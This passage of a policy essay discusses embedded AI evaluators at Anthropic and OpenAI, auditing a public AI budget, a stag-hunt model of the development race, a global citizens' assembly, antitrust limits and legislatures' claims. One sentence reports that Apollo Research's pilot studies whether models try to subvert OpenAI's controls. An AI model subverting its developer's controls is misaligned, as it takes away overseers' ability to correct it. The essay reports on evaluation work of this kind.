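Outsiders now work inside two AI developers, and they could in principle check whether money from a public budget had reached the projects it was meant for. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

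OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Both pilots are narrow in scope, and neither would last long enough to follow a year's spending.

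Amodei's pledge would fit a public budget better. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge as giving evaluators the job of verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". If Anthropic committed to following the result of a public vote, checking that it did would arguably be part of this job. The work would need accountants as well as AI researchers, because someone has to trace chips and staff time. Anthropic also works with Accenture, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As a large consulting firm, Accenture may be better suited to this work.

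Confidentiality would limit what the public learned. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A budget auditor should have the same right. The auditor could then report that the company had supplied fewer chips than it promised, even if the company kept the number confidential.

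Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and the two groups share a research centre. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The power to revoke is the most serious problem, although expelling the evaluators would itself be an alarming public signal. A contract could deal with much of the problem by letting the body that runs the public vote choose the auditor and pay it from money the company had already put in escrow.

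### An assembly independent of companies and governments

Landemore and Tang think evaluators the companies invite can't solve a larger problem, which is that AI developers say they want to slow down but don't trust one another to do it. The United States and China distrust each other in the same way, and American companies cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep racing.

They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, and any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag is worth more to each hunter than the hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. With invented values, a developer's choice might look like this:

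| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better if p is above two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of slowing down should race, since racing is worth 2.5 and slowing down is worth 2. If trustworthy inspections raised the chance to 80 percent, the developer should slow down, since slowing down would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8.

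This depends on the developer preferring a shared slowdown to leading alone. If racing ahead of a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice even if the developer fully trusted its rival. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead is worth less because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Some executives and governments evidently disagree, or think the risk of ruin is small, and inspections alone won't change their minds.

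For those who would slow down if others did, Landemore and Tang want both verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators can verify, but they can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the risk limits. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had already argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) for choosing citizens at random to govern AI. Landemore puts more emphasis on independence here than in her earlier plan, which relied on the companies to interview their users.

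Two arrangements from the same month involve the public much less. On 29 September, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to coordinate incident reports and testing before release. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the brokers' system works only because a federal agency oversees it, and SAFA has no such overseer.

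| | White House accord | SAFA | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Company executives and the president | The companies that fund it | People from around the world |
| Who checks compliance | Company boards | A body the companies fund | Evaluators, with the assembly as witness |
| Who can punish a breach | No public authority | No public authority | Nobody; it relies on mutual trust |

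The assembly would have the best claim to represent the public, but it doesn't yet exist and would need the companies' permission to see anything secret. The Chinese government would also have to let Chinese members speak freely, or the US government would not trust the result. SAFA can probably start work much sooner, and its tests could be useful even though the public is not involved in SAFA.

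An assembly wouldn't replace a participatory budget. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at setting norms and limits in advance, but poor at technical diagnosis and emergencies. This fits One Project's plan to use them to set red lines. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is trying to establish such deliberation within international AI governance, which would give an assembly a sponsor other than the companies.

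### Competitors, antitrust law and shareholders

A company that lets the public direct part of its budget may fall behind rivals that don't. This is unlikely with a pot the size of the People-First AI Fund, which costs about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The risk becomes serious if the public controls a tenth of the company's chips or can delay a release. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes don't have to be slow and that better decisions may even speed up innovation. That may be true of a well-run budget, but chips used for safety tests still aren't available to train the company's next model.

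Companies could share the burden by each pledging, for example, 2 percent of their computing power on condition that three rivals do the same. Antitrust law would then apply, and it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A company that sets up a public budget alone makes no such agreement. A joint fund for safety research is also fairly easy to defend, and a 1984 American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research before condemning it. An agreement to delay releasing models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Signing separately with an independent body wouldn't necessarily protect the companies if each signed only because the others would.

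The White House accord approves of regular meetings between the companies on safety standards, and Austin likens this approval to "a soft antitrust waiver". The waiver is weak because the administration, which has threatened companies that try to slow down, could still prosecute other agreements, and customers or states could sue even over an approved one. A statute that required the same contribution from every developer would be far safer legally, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

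Directors' duties to shareholders are less of an obstacle than they seem. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good against profit. Directors of ordinary companies such as Meta have less freedom, but courts rarely overrule a business decision that could plausibly help the company, and a public budget might improve its reputation or help it avoid regulation. A fixed budget is easier to justify than a promise to follow the public's decisions on any matter, because directors know its maximum cost. However, the duty to weigh the public good does little for the public, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting it.

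### Whether legislatures have a better claim

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich questions whether the public needs a direct say in AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out his argument and reply to it in *Beyond Participatory AI*. He argues that participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. He thinks people have a claim to take part when an institution coerces them, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. In his view, AI does none of these by itself. A court that uses an algorithm coerces people, but it already did so without one. He supports deliberation about AI but denies that more participation is always better.

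If he is right, elected legislatures seem the natural bodies to decide. They already control the courts and agencies that use AI, and they can regulate the companies that make it. Every adult citizen can vote for them, whereas a vote run by a company might attract 2 percent of an electorate that the company chose.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, and that this too is coercion. That is a very broad use of "coercion". People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and most are content to have legislators and regulators oversee it. The reply shows that AI needs democratic control, but not that each company needs its own public vote.

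Harm to outsiders is a better justification. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing a decision is strongest when it affects third parties who can't reasonably avoid the effects, and when the stakes are high enough to justify the cost of consulting them. Safety research at an AI developer meets these conditions. A legislature can set minimum standards, but it won't decide whether a company spends its next $2 million on a study of deception or a study of distressed teenagers. Executives decide that now, so a participatory budget would take authority from them, not legislators.

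This defence doesn't extend to an assembly that sets the pace of AI development for the whole world, since legislatures could reasonably claim that decision. But they may not use their authority. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, yet Congress is gridlocked. Legislatures also can't speak for people in other countries who would bear the same risks. A company could respect legislatures' better claim by writing into its contract that any later law overrides the public's vote, provided it doesn't lobby for such a law to escape a result it dislikes.
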